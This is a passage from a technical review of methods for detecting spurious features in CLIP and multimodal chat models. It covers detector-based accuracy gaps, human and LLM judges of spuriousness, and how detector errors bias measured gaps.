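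Yang and colleagues mention this result only in passing, without accuracy figures or prompts, which limits how informative it is. The lack of a drop in accuracy also doesn't show that CLIP hasn't learned the correlation between gender and hair colour, since gender could affect its hair-colour scores without changing its answers.

Still, the result is a good reason to search each model separately. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers have usually built test sets for spurious features around the failures of models trained on ImageNet. Such a test set may show that CLIP avoids other models' mistakes but fail to reveal CLIP's own. The search on ImageNet avoids part of this problem because it uses CLIP's errors to identify suspicious concepts. But it still uses ImageNet's pictures, so it can't find a dependence that appears only in other kinds of image.

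### What a list of object names leaves out

The search can only find concepts that are on the list and that the detector can recognise. Yang and colleagues note that an object detector may miss lighting and contrast. A better detector alone wouldn't fix this, because such factors were hardly on the list. Visual Genome workers were instructed to record nothing when a description mentioned no object, as in "it is a sunny day".

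Visual Genome also stores the properties of objects, such as size, material and colour, separately from their names. A worker who read about a standing woman would record "woman" as an object and "standing" as an attribute. If the researchers used only the object names, as they describe, the search could not have found the yellow of taxis, their own example of a healthy attribute that a model may overemphasise.

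The annotations also leave out relationships between objects. An image of a baby with a pacifier in its mouth gets the same annotation as an image of a baby lying next to a pacifier, although the first may be much easier for CLIP to classify.

Some of these gaps in the vocabulary would be easy to fill. OWL-ViT accepts any short text, and Minderer and colleagues show it working with queries such as "pink book" and "green apple". One could add combinations of attributes and objects to the list, but this would make it much longer.

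OWL-ViT can also search for things that are hard to name, using an image as the query instead of text. In one example, it found the right species from the text "swallowtail butterfly" but not from "luna moth". When the query was an image of a luna moth, it gave the correct species the highest score. Someone who notices an odd pattern in a few of CLIP's errors could crop it from one image and search for it in the others. A person has to notice the pattern first, so this can't replace the automatic search.

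For lighting and similar factors, Yang and colleagues suggest annotating each test image with properties such as contrast, blur, lighting and camera angle, and then looking for drops in accuracy as before. This is straightforward in principle, because one can measure an accuracy gap for any property that divides the images into two groups. Average brightness is easy to compute from the pixels, and one could then compare accuracy on the darkest fifth of the pacifier pictures with accuracy on the rest. Camera angle takes more work, since someone has to label it or train a model to estimate it.

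Properties like brightness also need a cut-off, and the choice between, say, the darkest fifth and the darkest third of the pictures is arbitrary. Someone who tries many cut-offs and reports the largest gap will tend to exaggerate its size. Yang and colleagues also recommend using methods like Barlow, which starts from neurons, alongside their own. A neuron may respond to a texture or a kind of light that a list of objects leaves out.

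## Who decides that a feature is spurious: human checks and automated substitutes

An accuracy gap doesn't show whether a concept is spurious or part of the class. Suppose CLIP's accuracy on boats is 40 points higher when the picture includes a sail, and also 40 points higher when it includes a pier. Only the pier is spurious, since a sail is part of many boats. Yang and colleagues therefore have a domain expert or practitioner review the top-ranked concepts and judge which are spurious.

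### The taxi, the can and the pencil

Yang and colleagues count a taxi's yellow colour as a healthy feature, unlike the water behind a boat. A boat classifier should ignore the water. A model that misses white taxis still has a fault, but it would lose useful evidence if it ignored colour.

"Can" may be a poor description of what CLIP responds to in images of can openers, even though the can seems easy to call spurious because it isn't part of the opener. Yang and colleagues note that the metal parts of cans and can openers look alike, so CLIP may be using the same visual feature for both. This could be one reason why their attempt to make CLIP rely less on the can failed, with worst-group accuracy falling from 75% before fine-tuning to 68% or 72% afterwards, depending on the version of their method. They also mention the great variety of can openers and the shortage of images of some kinds.

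A pencil is often inside a pencil sharpener, though it isn't part of one. It shows what the object around it is for, and a person who couldn't otherwise identify the sharpener would use that clue. Whether CLIP should rely on it depends on the application. CLIP may fail on a shop's catalogue, where sharpeners appear alone, but the clue may help more often than it hurts in photographs of people at their desks.

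The accuracy gap for pencils is also a little odd. CLIP confuses sharpeners with pencil cases, and pencils are common in pictures of both, so a pencil alone shouldn't help CLIP much to tell them apart. Perhaps the useful clue is a pencil sticking out of a small hole, which can't be described by a list of object names.

Whether such a feature counts as spurious can depend on the definition. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, require that the feature have "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data. Their example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand, which has no bearing on the patient's age. The pencil may not be spurious by that standard, because people have a good reason to photograph it with a sharpener, but it is spurious if the term covers anything that isn't part of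 the object. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that someone with domain expertise ultimately has to decide.

### What the judge sees

Yang and colleagues suggest that whoever judges whether a feature is spurious use domain knowledge or saliency maps from Grad-CAM or a similar method. The judge can tell from domain knowledge alone that a can is not part of a can opener. A saliency map may help show whether CLIP uses the can, but not whether the can is part of the opener.

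The judge also needs example images to see what the detector marked, for instance which kind of ring it found in the pictures of whistles.

The researchers themselves judged which features were spurious for the published list. They don't mention a written rule, a second judge or any disagreements, so it's hard to say whether another team would have picked the same five suspect features from the ranking.

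The method saves a lot of labour. Computing the gap by hand for one concept in one ImageNet class means checking about 1,300 images. Five concepts for each of 1,000 classes would take 6.5 million checks, and the person would have to know in advance which concepts to look for. If a detector marks the images instead, a judge makes at most 5,000 decisions, one per class-concept pair, and far fewer if they review only the top of the ranking. This comparison is fair only if the detector's marks are good enough to replace human ones.

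### Crowd workers with a fixed question

Singla and Feizi used a more formal procedure for Salient ImageNet. For each class, they selected five neurons that contributed strongly to predicting it. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw one panel highlighting what the neuron responded to and another describing the class, with three example photographs. They answered whether the highlighted content was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each feature, and it counted as spurious if most of them chose a separate object or the background.

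The first round covered 232 classes, including those with the highest and lowest accuracy across several models. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, or 14%. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), extended the procedure to the other 768 classes, which brought the total to 630 spurious features out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. These shares don't predict how many features a judge would call spurious in a ranking by accuracy gap, because Singla and Feizi chose features by their importance to the prediction.

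The workers' question also differs from Singla and Feizi's written definition, under which a taxi's yellow would be spurious. A worker who sees a highlighted yellow door would say it is part of the main object, so the yellow would count as core. People can probably answer a question about location more consistently than one about definitions. The location question also has clear answers for the can and the pencil, since both are separate objects, but those answers don't show whether a clue is harmful or harmless.

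The follow-up also tested whether verdicts based on a few images held for many more. Workers first saw what a neuron responded to in the five images that activated it most. They then checked whether the maps highlighted the same thing in up to 260 images per class. The maps did so for 96% of the core features but only 87% of the spurious ones. Anyone who judges an accuracy gap from a few example images runs a similar risk of seeing a pattern that doesn't hold more widely.

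### Saliency maps and unknown features

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice that a model relies on the wrong features. To create models with known faults, they added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They then added the same signal to images that a model had assigned to other classes and measured how often its prediction switched to the class trained with the signal. They classed the model as spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time.

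The researchers compared four ways of making saliency maps, though not Grad-CAM. If a model relies only on the tag, the ideal map highlights only the tag. They scored each map's similarity to this ideal, with 1 for an identical image. On dog photographs with a tag, the spurious model's maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88. The normal model ignored the tag, yet its maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81. With the simplest method, the normal model's maps scored slightly higher than the spurious model's, at 0.76 compared with 0.71.

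The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it, so a highlighted tag can't confirm a suspicion that the model relies on it. The methods also struggled to show when a model did rely on the blurred background.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and didn't tell the others. These were the median ratings for the spurious model:

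| What participants saw | Not told about signals | Told about signals |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but the median fell below the midpoint only for those who both knew about the signals and used TCAV. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named beforehand.

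A ranked list of accuracy gaps names possible spurious features. Someone who reads that "baby" has a gap of 62 points for pacifiers knows what to look for, like the participants who knew about the signals. But even those participants didn't reject the spurious model when they had only saliency maps. So a map that highlights the baby's face may add little information beyond the gap.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective even for unknown spurious features. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation. A good score would show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but not that people notice it.

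### Describing a group of failures

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested a related skill, working out what a group of images has in common. Slice discovery algorithms find groups of similar images that contain many errors, without using a list of concepts. A person then has to identify what the images share, such as stop signs in snow.

In the study, 15 computer science students did this task for a ResNet-18 that the researchers had trained to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and wrote down, for each group, where they thought the model did badly. Some groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on images that matched each description. A description counted as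 correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the class as a whole.

The students wrote 180 descriptions, and the researchers found enough matching images to test 136 of them. Only 51% of those tested were correct. The share was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

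Descriptions that matched a group well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the algorithms look for errors. They may return 20 misclassified pictures of broccoli on pizza even if the model gets most pictures of broccoli on pizza right.

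The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each group, and all three described the same thing for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms. They gave three different descriptions for another 30%.

Searching by accuracy gap avoids much of this difficulty, because the detector's query already names the concept and the gap is calculated from all the images of the class, including those the model gets right. But the difficulty returns when a judge tries to explain a gap by looking at examples. A few misclassified pacifiers may all be small, and size would then seem a convincing explanation even if CLIP recognises most small pacifiers.

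As one remedy, Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people counter-evidence. For the pacifier, this would be pictures without a baby that CLIP gets right and pictures with a baby that it gets wrong. These should be easy to find, since computing the gap has already sorted the images.

The 20-point rule also shows how much a verdict can depend on the chosen standard. It compares a group with the whole class, so it corresponds to $p\,\delta$ in the earlier formula, which can't be larger than the gap. CLIP's accuracy on erasers is 18.5 points lower without a hand than with one, so this study would count the statement "CLIP does worse on erasers without a hand" as incorrect, although Yang and colleagues list it as a finding.

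Neither this study nor the one by Adebayo and colleagues tested how well people judge whether a named concept belongs to a class, which is the judgement that a ranking of accuracy gaps requires. People may well be better at this than at diagnosing a model.

### Handing the verdict to a language model

In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) first made such judgements by hand and then automated them. They studied methods that improve a vision-language model by giving it descriptions of each class. A language model describing a mountain bike may list its wheels and handle, but also trees and a road. For each item, the researchers looked at heat maps for five images and decided whether it was part of the main object. They judged about 6% of the items spurious. Removing those items raised accuracy on new classes from 65.3% to 67.7% with one method and from 66.1% to 67.7%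 with another, which is some evidence that the human judgements were useful.

In their automated version, a multimodal language model first filters out the items that belong to the class. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts the class from scores for named concepts, then gives a weight for each remaining item. Only those with a large weight count as spurious.

Having a language model judge which listed items are spurious relies on it to distinguish an object from its surroundings, which it doesn't do reliably when it writes the descriptions. Tian and colleagues told the model to focus on the mountain bike itself, and gave similar instructions for other classes, but the share of spurious items fell only from 6.1% to 5.8%. Judging an item on a list may be easier than leaving it out of a description, but that ability needs to be tested separately.

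Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, use a language model to propose the concepts as well. They examine multimodal chat models, which answer questions about images in text. The procedure for each class is as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4 for objects and background elements that commonly appear in pictures of the class but aren't part of it, 32 candidates in all.
2. Remove duplicates and any candidate that shares a word with the class name. Then ask GPT-4 a series of filter questions, such as whether the candidate is part of the object and whether nearly all such objects have it.
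3. Use the detector OWLv2 to score every image for each remaining candidate. The score is that of the most confident box, or zero if there is none.
4. Take the $K$ images with the highest scores and the $K$ with the lowest, and ask the chat model in three different wordings whether the object is in the picture.
5. Compute the gap for each candidate and report the one with the largest.

If $a(x)$ is the share of the three answers that are "yes" for image $x$, and $U^+$ and $U^-$ are the sets of images with the highest and lowest scores, the gap is

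$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x\in U^+}a(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x\in U^-}a(x).$$

Unlike the gap in the CLIP study, this gap needs no confidence threshold, because it leaves out the uncertain images in the middle. With $K=50$ and about 1,300 images in an ImageNet class, it leaves out more than 90% of the images, so the result describes only the clearest cases.

### What the filters let through

The rule about shared words would remove three of the five suspects that Yang and colleagues published ("baby" for baby pacifier, "can" for can opener and "pencil" for pencil sharpener), leaving at most the hand and the ring. The rule presumably exists to exclude candidates that merely repeat the class name, but a class name often mentions what people use the object on, and photographs of the object often show that thing too.

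Another filter removes pairs that nearly always occur together, such as a train and a railroad, the example given in its prompt. But an auditor might want to check such pairs among the first, because if nearly every train in the training data is on rails, a model has had little opportunity to learn what a train looks like without them. The search would also miss the yellow of taxis, because GPT-4 lists only physical objects and a further filter rejects properties.

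Other candidates pass the filter when they shouldn't. In the COCO results, the concept with the largest gap for "airplane" is a turbine for four of the five models. A turbine is part of many airplanes, and one filter question asks whether the candidate is part of the object. For "carrot", the concept with the largest gap is "vegetable" for all five models, with gaps of 25 to 34 points. A carrot is a vegetable, so OWLv2 probably gave its highest scores to pictures with large, clear carrots. For "bed", the concept is a sheet, with gaps of 22 to 35 points, and whether a sheet is part of a bed is debatable.

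Hosseini and colleagues write that a large positive gap indicates that a feature is truly spurious. This assumes that GPT-4's filters have correctly identified which features belong to the class, but the turbine and vegetable examples show that the filters are sometimes wrong. Two other language models proposed candidates similar to GPT-4's, and about half were nearly identical for the 15 classes of HardImageNet, a set chosen for its strong spurious features. This shows that the proposals don't depend much on the choice of language model, but the models could all make the same mistakes.

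The researchers used human judges to check the detector's marks and recompute some gaps, but didn't ask them whether the reported concepts were spurious. They used GPT-4 for that instead. The procedure also isn't always free of human supervision, since they mention a manual review of the detector's results for HardImageNet.

### Gaps in chat models

The main results cover five models. The columns below show how often each model recognised an object that was in the picture and how often it reported an object that was absent. Both rates are averaged over the COCO classes, using the concept with the largest gap for each class.

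| Model | Recognised, with concept | Recognised, without | Falsely reported, with concept | Falsely reported, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |

Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest of the five models. On a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, its recognition rate fell from 97.0% when the concept was present to 83.3% when it was absent. Hosseini and colleagues also report that, on HardImageNet, a GPT-5-series model was 22.7 percentage points more accurate at recognizing a gymnast's horizontal bar when the picture included a foam pit. Such gaps therefore persist in models newer than CLIP, although none of the models tested is among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

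The averages exaggerate the typical effect because the procedure reports only the largest gap for each class. When the researchers ranked the images at random and kept the largest of 16 gaps, GPT-4o-mini still had an average gap of 10.6 points on COCO, though this is well below the real figure of 20.4.

Waterbirds can be used to compare accuracy across backgrounds without relying on GPT-4's judgment, because the dataset's creators chose the backgrounds. Even though the researchers' prompt listed the kinds of bird that count as waterbirds, a Qwen model correctly classified 96.0% of landbirds on land but only 64.0% of those on water. For waterbirds, its accuracy was 94.6% on water and 81.4% on land.

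Warning a model about a spurious concept didn't help much. On HardImageNet, Qwen2-VL recognised 98.1% of objects when the concept was present and 91.9% when it was absent. When the prompt warned it not to rely on the strongest spurious concept, the figures were 97.0% and 88.9%, so the gap grew slightly.

### Reports of things that aren't there

The false reports in the table come from images without the object, which the accuracy gap leaves out. They give a second gap:

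$$P(\text{"yes"}\mid\text{concept, no object})-P(\text{"yes"}\mid\text{no concept, no object}).$$

Hosseini and colleagues used images of related things for COCO, such as other vehicles for "bus", and 5,000 images from other classes for ImageNet. Their fire hydrant example shows both kinds of failure. Llama 3.2 recognised hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It falsely reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random images without one.

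This second gap rules out one possible confounder, the size of the object. If there is no pacifier in the picture, the pacifier's size can't explain why the model predicts one. When a concept has large gaps of both kinds, the evidence that the model relies on it is considerably stronger.

One could do the same with CLIP by counting how often it predicts "baby pacifier" for pictures of other classes, with and without a baby. Pictures of water bottles would be a good first test, since CLIP mistakes pacifiers for water bottles.

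Identifying false reports, however, relies heavily on complete labels. The researchers excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO's annotators often left them unlabelled. Similar problems probably remain in other classes. For "cup", tea is one of the strongest concepts, with a gap of 35 points for Qwen2-VL. Tea is usually in a cup, so the model may have correctly reported an unlabelled one. For "sandwich", mustard raised the rate of false reports by 67 points in two models. If the pictures with mustard mostly show hot dogs, which have a separate class in COCO, the models' only mistake was to classify hot dogs as sandwiches.

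### Search results without labels

To measure either kind of gap, someone must know what is in each picture. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for image search, where there may be no labels and no right answer. A search of a photo collection for "person" returns the images whose vectors are most similar to the word's vector. If all the photos show people, one can check whether the top results differ from the rest.

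The method first has a captioning model describe every image. A language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, such as "smiling" or "black shirt", and software groups words with the same meaning. For each concept $e$, it then computes

$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e),$$

where $p_{\text{top}}$ is the share of the top results with the concept and $p_{\text{all}}$ is its share of the whole collection. To check that a difference isn't due to a few images, the method repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples and keeps the concept only if the 95% interval excludes zero. The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, a captioning model's errors don't reverse the direction of the difference.

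When the researchers searched for "person" in FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age, the results from the model AIMv2 over-represented Asian women by 18.7 points compared with the whole collection, Asian men by 16.9 points and smiling people by 12.3 points. They repeated the search on another collection of faces, UTKFace. Of the 15 differences they could compare across several models, 14 went in the same direction in both collections, so most are probably not peculiar to one collection. In the exception, one CLIP model ranked smiling people lower on FairFace but slightly higher on UTKFace.

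Parent and colleagues turned a random half of a set of television pictures grey, then used CLIP to search the set for "expensive". None of the top 20 results were grey. If colour made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in a million. Because the researchers chose the grey images at random, nothing else about the televisions can explain the result. The test also shows that captions can reveal a property such as colour, which a list of object names would leave out.

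To compare SPELUNKA with other methods, the researchers used the concepts it found to predict which images would be in the top 5% for a query. With 16 concepts, the average AUROC was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is evidence that the concepts are related to the ranking, but not that they are spurious, because a concept that properly belongs to the query would help the prediction just as much.

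Rankings can reveal effects on scores that are too small to change any answer, such as a smile that moves a face up the results for "person". But a tiny difference in scores can also change the top results a great deal without mattering for any other task.

SPELUNKA also has no equivalent of GPT-4's filter questions about what belongs to a class. It treats the whole collection as the standard, so every departure from it looks like an unwanted association. That is reasonable for "person" on FairFace, since smiling has no bearing on whether someone is a person. But if someone searches the same collection for "happy", smiling faces should be over-represented, and the formula gives the same kind of result. Parent and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't assess whether an association is harmful or relevant, and they write that it can't replace human judgement where the stakes are high.

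## Detector errors, small groups and many comparisons

The can in can-opener pictures can be called a spurious feature only if CLIP really classifies these pictures more accurately when a can is present. The published gap of 45 points could be wrong because the detector marked the wrong pictures. It could also be due to chance, which is more likely if few pictures contain a can or if someone searched hundreds of concepts for the largest gap.

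### Detector errors that shrink a gap

Suppose a detector has sorted the images of a class into marked and unmarked ones. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of marked images that really contain the concept, and its negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unmarked images that really lack it. Let CLIP's accuracy be $a_1$ on images with the concept and $a_0$ on those without. If the detector's errors are unrelated to whether CLIP is right, each group is a simple mixture:

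$$\mathrm{acc}(\text{marked})=\mathrm{PPV}\,a_1+(1-\mathrm{PPV})\,a_0,$$

$$\mathrm{acc}(\text{unmarked})=(1-\mathrm{NPV})\,a_1+\mathrm{NPV}\,a_0.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\delta_{\text{observed}}=(\mathrm{PPV}+\mathrm{NPV}-1)\,\delta_{\text{true}}.$$

For example, suppose CLIP's accuracy is 80% on images with the concept and 40% on images without it, a gap of 40 points. With a PPV of 0.9 and an NPV of 0.8, accuracy is 76% on the marked images and 48% on the unmarked ones, so the gap appears to be 28 points, or 0.7 times its true size. For a detector that marks images at random, this factor is zero and every gap disappears. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, credits this result to a 1973 paper by Aigner.

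The factor depends on both the detector and how common the concept is. Suppose a detector marks 80% of the images with a concept and 5% of those without it. If 650 of a class's 1,300 images contain the concept, a true gap of 40 points is measured as 31. If only 65 do, more than half of the marked images are false alarms, and the same gap is measured as 18. A ranking by observed gap would put the common concept well above the rare one, even though CLIP's true accuracy gap is the same for both.

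Epidemiologists have the same problem with records of who was exposed to what. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* gives the example of a workplace hazard that affects 20% of workers and raises their risk of lung cancer by 50%. If the exposure records have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, a study will find an increase of only about 20%.

According to *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*, errors of this kind lower a study's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, but aren't expected to raise the rate of false positives. They can still raise the share of findings that are false. Suppose 20 of 500 concepts really affect CLIP, and a test wrongly flags 5% of the other 480, which is 24 concepts. With a power of 80%, the test also finds 16 of the real ones, so 60% of its findings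 are false. If detector errors cut the power to 40%, it finds only 8 real ones, and 75% of its findings are false.

Anyone who knows the factor can divide the measured gap by it to recover the true gap. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) tested this on the difference between two groups in how often a model recognises positive cases, which has the same form as the accuracy gap. One model used footballers' age and playing ability to predict whether they earned more than the median wage. Another used their names to predict whether they were English or German. Estimating the factor from 250 players and dividing by it cut the average error in the gap from 8.3 points to 4.6.

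The correction failed on a dataset of incomes, where the corrected gap between men and women was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. The formula assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated, but here the models used mostly the same information and their errors were related.

### Detector errors that create a gap

If the detector tends to fail on the same images as CLIP, a gap can appear for a concept that makes no difference at all. Consider a class with 1,000 images, half of them clear and half dark:

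| Images | Number | With the concept | Marked by the detector | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| Dark | 500 | 250 | 75 | 50% |

CLIP's accuracy depends only on the light. It is 70% both on images with the concept and on images without it, so the true gap is zero. But the detector finds the concept in 90% of the clear images that contain it and in only 30% of the dark ones. It marks 300 images, of which 225 are clear, and CLIP is right on 240 of the 300, or 80%. Of the 700 unmarked images, only 275 are clear, and CLIP is right on 460 of the 700, or 65.7%. The observed gap is therefore about 14 points.

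The detector gives no false alarms in this example, so someone who looked only at the marked images would find every mark correct. Light isn't a confounder here in the ordinary sense either, because the concept is equally common in clear and dark images. The detector's marks create the connection. (Some confounders would remain even with perfect marks, but that is a separate problem.)

Farahat gives an exact formula for the general case:

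$$\delta_{\text{observed}}=(\mathrm{PPV}+\mathrm{NPV}-1)\,\delta_{\text{true}}+\kappa_1\Delta_1+\kappa_0\Delta_0.$$

Here $\Delta_1$ is CLIP's accuracy on the images where the detector found the concept, minus its accuracy on those where the detector missed it. $\Delta_0$ compares false alarms with correctly unmarked images in the same way. If the detector misses a share $m$ of the images with the concept, the first weight is

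$$\kappa_1=\mathrm{PPV}\cdot m+(1-\mathrm{NPV})(1-m).$$

In the example, CLIP is right on 80% of the found cases and 55% of the missed ones, so $\Delta_1$ is 25 points. Multiplying this by the weight, 0.57, gives the 14-point gap. The weight is always at least $\mathrm{PPV}\cdot m$, so a detector that misses many cases can distort the gap considerably even if the missed cases are a small part of the unmarked group.

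Farahat found such errors in real data, using a language model to label 35,618 job postings as remote or not. The model hardly ever labelled an on-site job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote ones. The missed jobs also paid about 8% more than the remote jobs it caught, because the model tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and long postings were for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and on-site jobs was nearly 40% too small. Labelling more postings this way wouldn't help. In 200 resampled datasets of the same size, the usual 95% interval never contained the true gap.

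The errors shrank the gap in that case, but they can also create a gap where none exists. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* considers a drug with no effect and a risk factor that doubles the risk of an illness. If a database records 90% of the drug use among people with the risk factor and 50% among people without it, the drug appears to raise the risk of the illness by 10%.

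A more accurate detector doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of the gap. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, in a specially constructed case, even the best possible predictor of group membership can make a gap of zero look like a gap of 100 points. They also compared seven ways of predicting gender in the income data, all between 82% and 85% accurate. The true gap was 11.5 points, and the estimates ranged from 10 to 20, with the least accurate predictor coming closest.

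### Does the detector share CLIP's mistakes?

Awasthi and colleagues point out that errors would be unrelated if the two models used independent information, as with the footballers' names and ages. But an OWL-type detector and CLIP use the same pixels, and both start from contrastive training on images and text, which is good reason to doubt that their errors are unrelated.

The simplest concern is that some pictures are hard for both models. In a dark, blurred or cluttered picture, the detector may miss the baby and CLIP may miss the pacifier. This would happen with almost any detector, however it was trained.

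Because the detector and CLIP share a kind of training, captions may have taught both to associate babies with pacifiers. A clearly visible pacifier might then make the detector more likely to report a baby that isn't there. Some of the images marked "baby" would have no baby but an unusually clear pacifier, which CLIP would recognise anyway. In Farahat's formula, this is a positive $\Delta_0$.

Yang and colleagues don't report checking OWL-ViT's marks against human ones, so we don't know how much this affects their gaps. It probably doesn't explain the pacifier's whole gap of 62 points. The clear and dark images above differ by 40 points in accuracy, and the detector is three times as likely to find the concept in the clear ones, yet the false gap is only 14 points. For a false gap of 62 points, the two models' errors would have to be much more closely connected. Errors of this kind could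 fully explain the gaps of 15 points for the whistle's ring and 8 points for the pencil sharpener's pencil.

One could test this by having people label a few hundred pacifier images for whether they contain a baby. Among the images with a baby, one would compare CLIP's accuracy where OWL-ViT detected the baby and where it didn't. Among the images without a baby, one would compare CLIP's accuracy where OWL-ViT falsely detected one and where it didn't. If the accuracies are about equal within each comparison, the simple formula applies.

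Repeating the search with another detector takes less work but is less informative. Hosseini and colleagues, whose method SpurLens uses OWLv2 to find spurious features in chat models, also tried two other detectors. Grounding DINO gave many false positives with fairly high confidence, and YOLO World often missed objects. Their scores generally correlated well with OWLv2's, though this varied by class and concept. But agreement between detectors can't rule out shared errors. For example, all of them may fail on dark pictures.

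### Checking the marks by hand

Hosseini and colleagues ran two human checks of OWLv2. For 20 COCO classes and 25 ImageNet classes, people judged whether a concept was present in each of the ten images with the highest scores for it and the ten with the lowest.

| Dataset | Agreement on highest-scoring images | Agreement on lowest-scoring images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 89% | 96% | 93% |
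| ImageNet | 84% | 95% | 90% |

These percentages estimate PPV and NPV for the extreme images, so they can be used directly in the formula. If the errors are unrelated to the model's success, COCO gaps keep about 85% of their true size and ImageNet gaps about 79%. But the detector should do best on these extreme images. SpurLens calculates its gaps from the top and bottom 50 or 100 images, where agreement may be lower. A search with a confidence threshold, like the one on CLIP, also has to classify the doubtful images in the middle, so it probably keeps even less of the true gap.

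For the second check, people labelled the images for 20 object-concept pairs from COCO, and the researchers recalculated each gap from these labels. The correlation with the original gaps was 0.988. This is stronger evidence than the agreement rates, because related errors would also have changed the gaps. However, a high correlation only shows that the two sets of gaps rise and fall together, and it would be perfect even if the detector had shrunk every gap by a third.

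Farahat recommends checking a sample from both the marked and the unmarked group. In the example with clear and dark images, all the detector's errors are among the 700 unmarked images. Suppose someone checks 100 of these at random and finds the concept in 29, of which CLIP got 16 right. Each checked image represents seven images, so the unmarked group contains about 203 images with the concept, and CLIP is right on about 112 of them. Adding the 300 marked images, with 240 right, gives an accuracy of 352 out of 503, or 70%. The same calculation for the images without the concept also gives 70%, so the false gap disappears.

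Unlike dividing by a factor, this works even when the detector's errors are related to CLIP's. It has its own sampling error, particularly when each checked image stands for many others, as in Farahat's study, where one posting could stand for 300. Statistical models can make better use of a small sample. In simulations with 1,000 automatic labels and 100 human ones, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) got estimates close to the true values even when the errors in the automatic labels were strongly systematic.

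The person checking the images shouldn't see CLIP's answers. In Farahat's study, one reader judged which jobs were remote, and those judgements were about three times as strongly related to pay when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden, though the evidence for this difference was weak. Someone who expects CLIP to fail on images without a baby might likewise look harder for a baby in the images it got right.

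### When captioning errors preserve the direction of a difference

Parent and colleagues prove a related result for SPELUNKA, their method of comparing an image search's top results with the whole collection. SPELUNKA learns what is in each picture from a captioning model, which makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the captions mention a concept that is in the picture, and $\beta$ the probability that they mention one that isn't. If a share $q$ of a set of images contains the concept, the expected share of captions that mention it is

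$$\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\,q.$$

Subtracting this quantity for the whole collection from that for the top results cancels the first $\beta$ and leaves

$$E[\Delta_{\text{observed}}]=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

The expected difference has the right sign as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, even if the captioning model mentions some concepts too often and others too rarely.

The proof assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in the top results and in the whole collection. This may well be false, because a search model could rank clear pictures higher, and those are also easier to caption. Suppose 35% of the faces in the top results are smiling, compared with 40% in the collection. Suppose also that the captions mention a smile for 90% of the smiling faces in the top results but only 75% of those in the whole collection, and never mention one that isn't there. The observed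 shares of smiling faces are then 31.5% in the top results and 30% in the collection, so smiling faces appear over-represented when they are under-represented.

The accuracy gap keeps its sign if a similar assumption holds, namely that the detector's error rates are the same on images that CLIP gets right and images that it gets wrong. This assumption fails in the example with clear and dark images, because CLIP and the detector are both right more often on the clear ones.

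Parent and colleagues compared three captioning models and found that the differences were mostly in the same direction for all three. This is evidence that the differences don't come from one model's errors, but all three may be less accurate on the same pictures.

They also give a version of the proof for finite samples. With $k$ top results from $n$ images, the observed difference is within

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\right)\log\tfrac4\eta}$$

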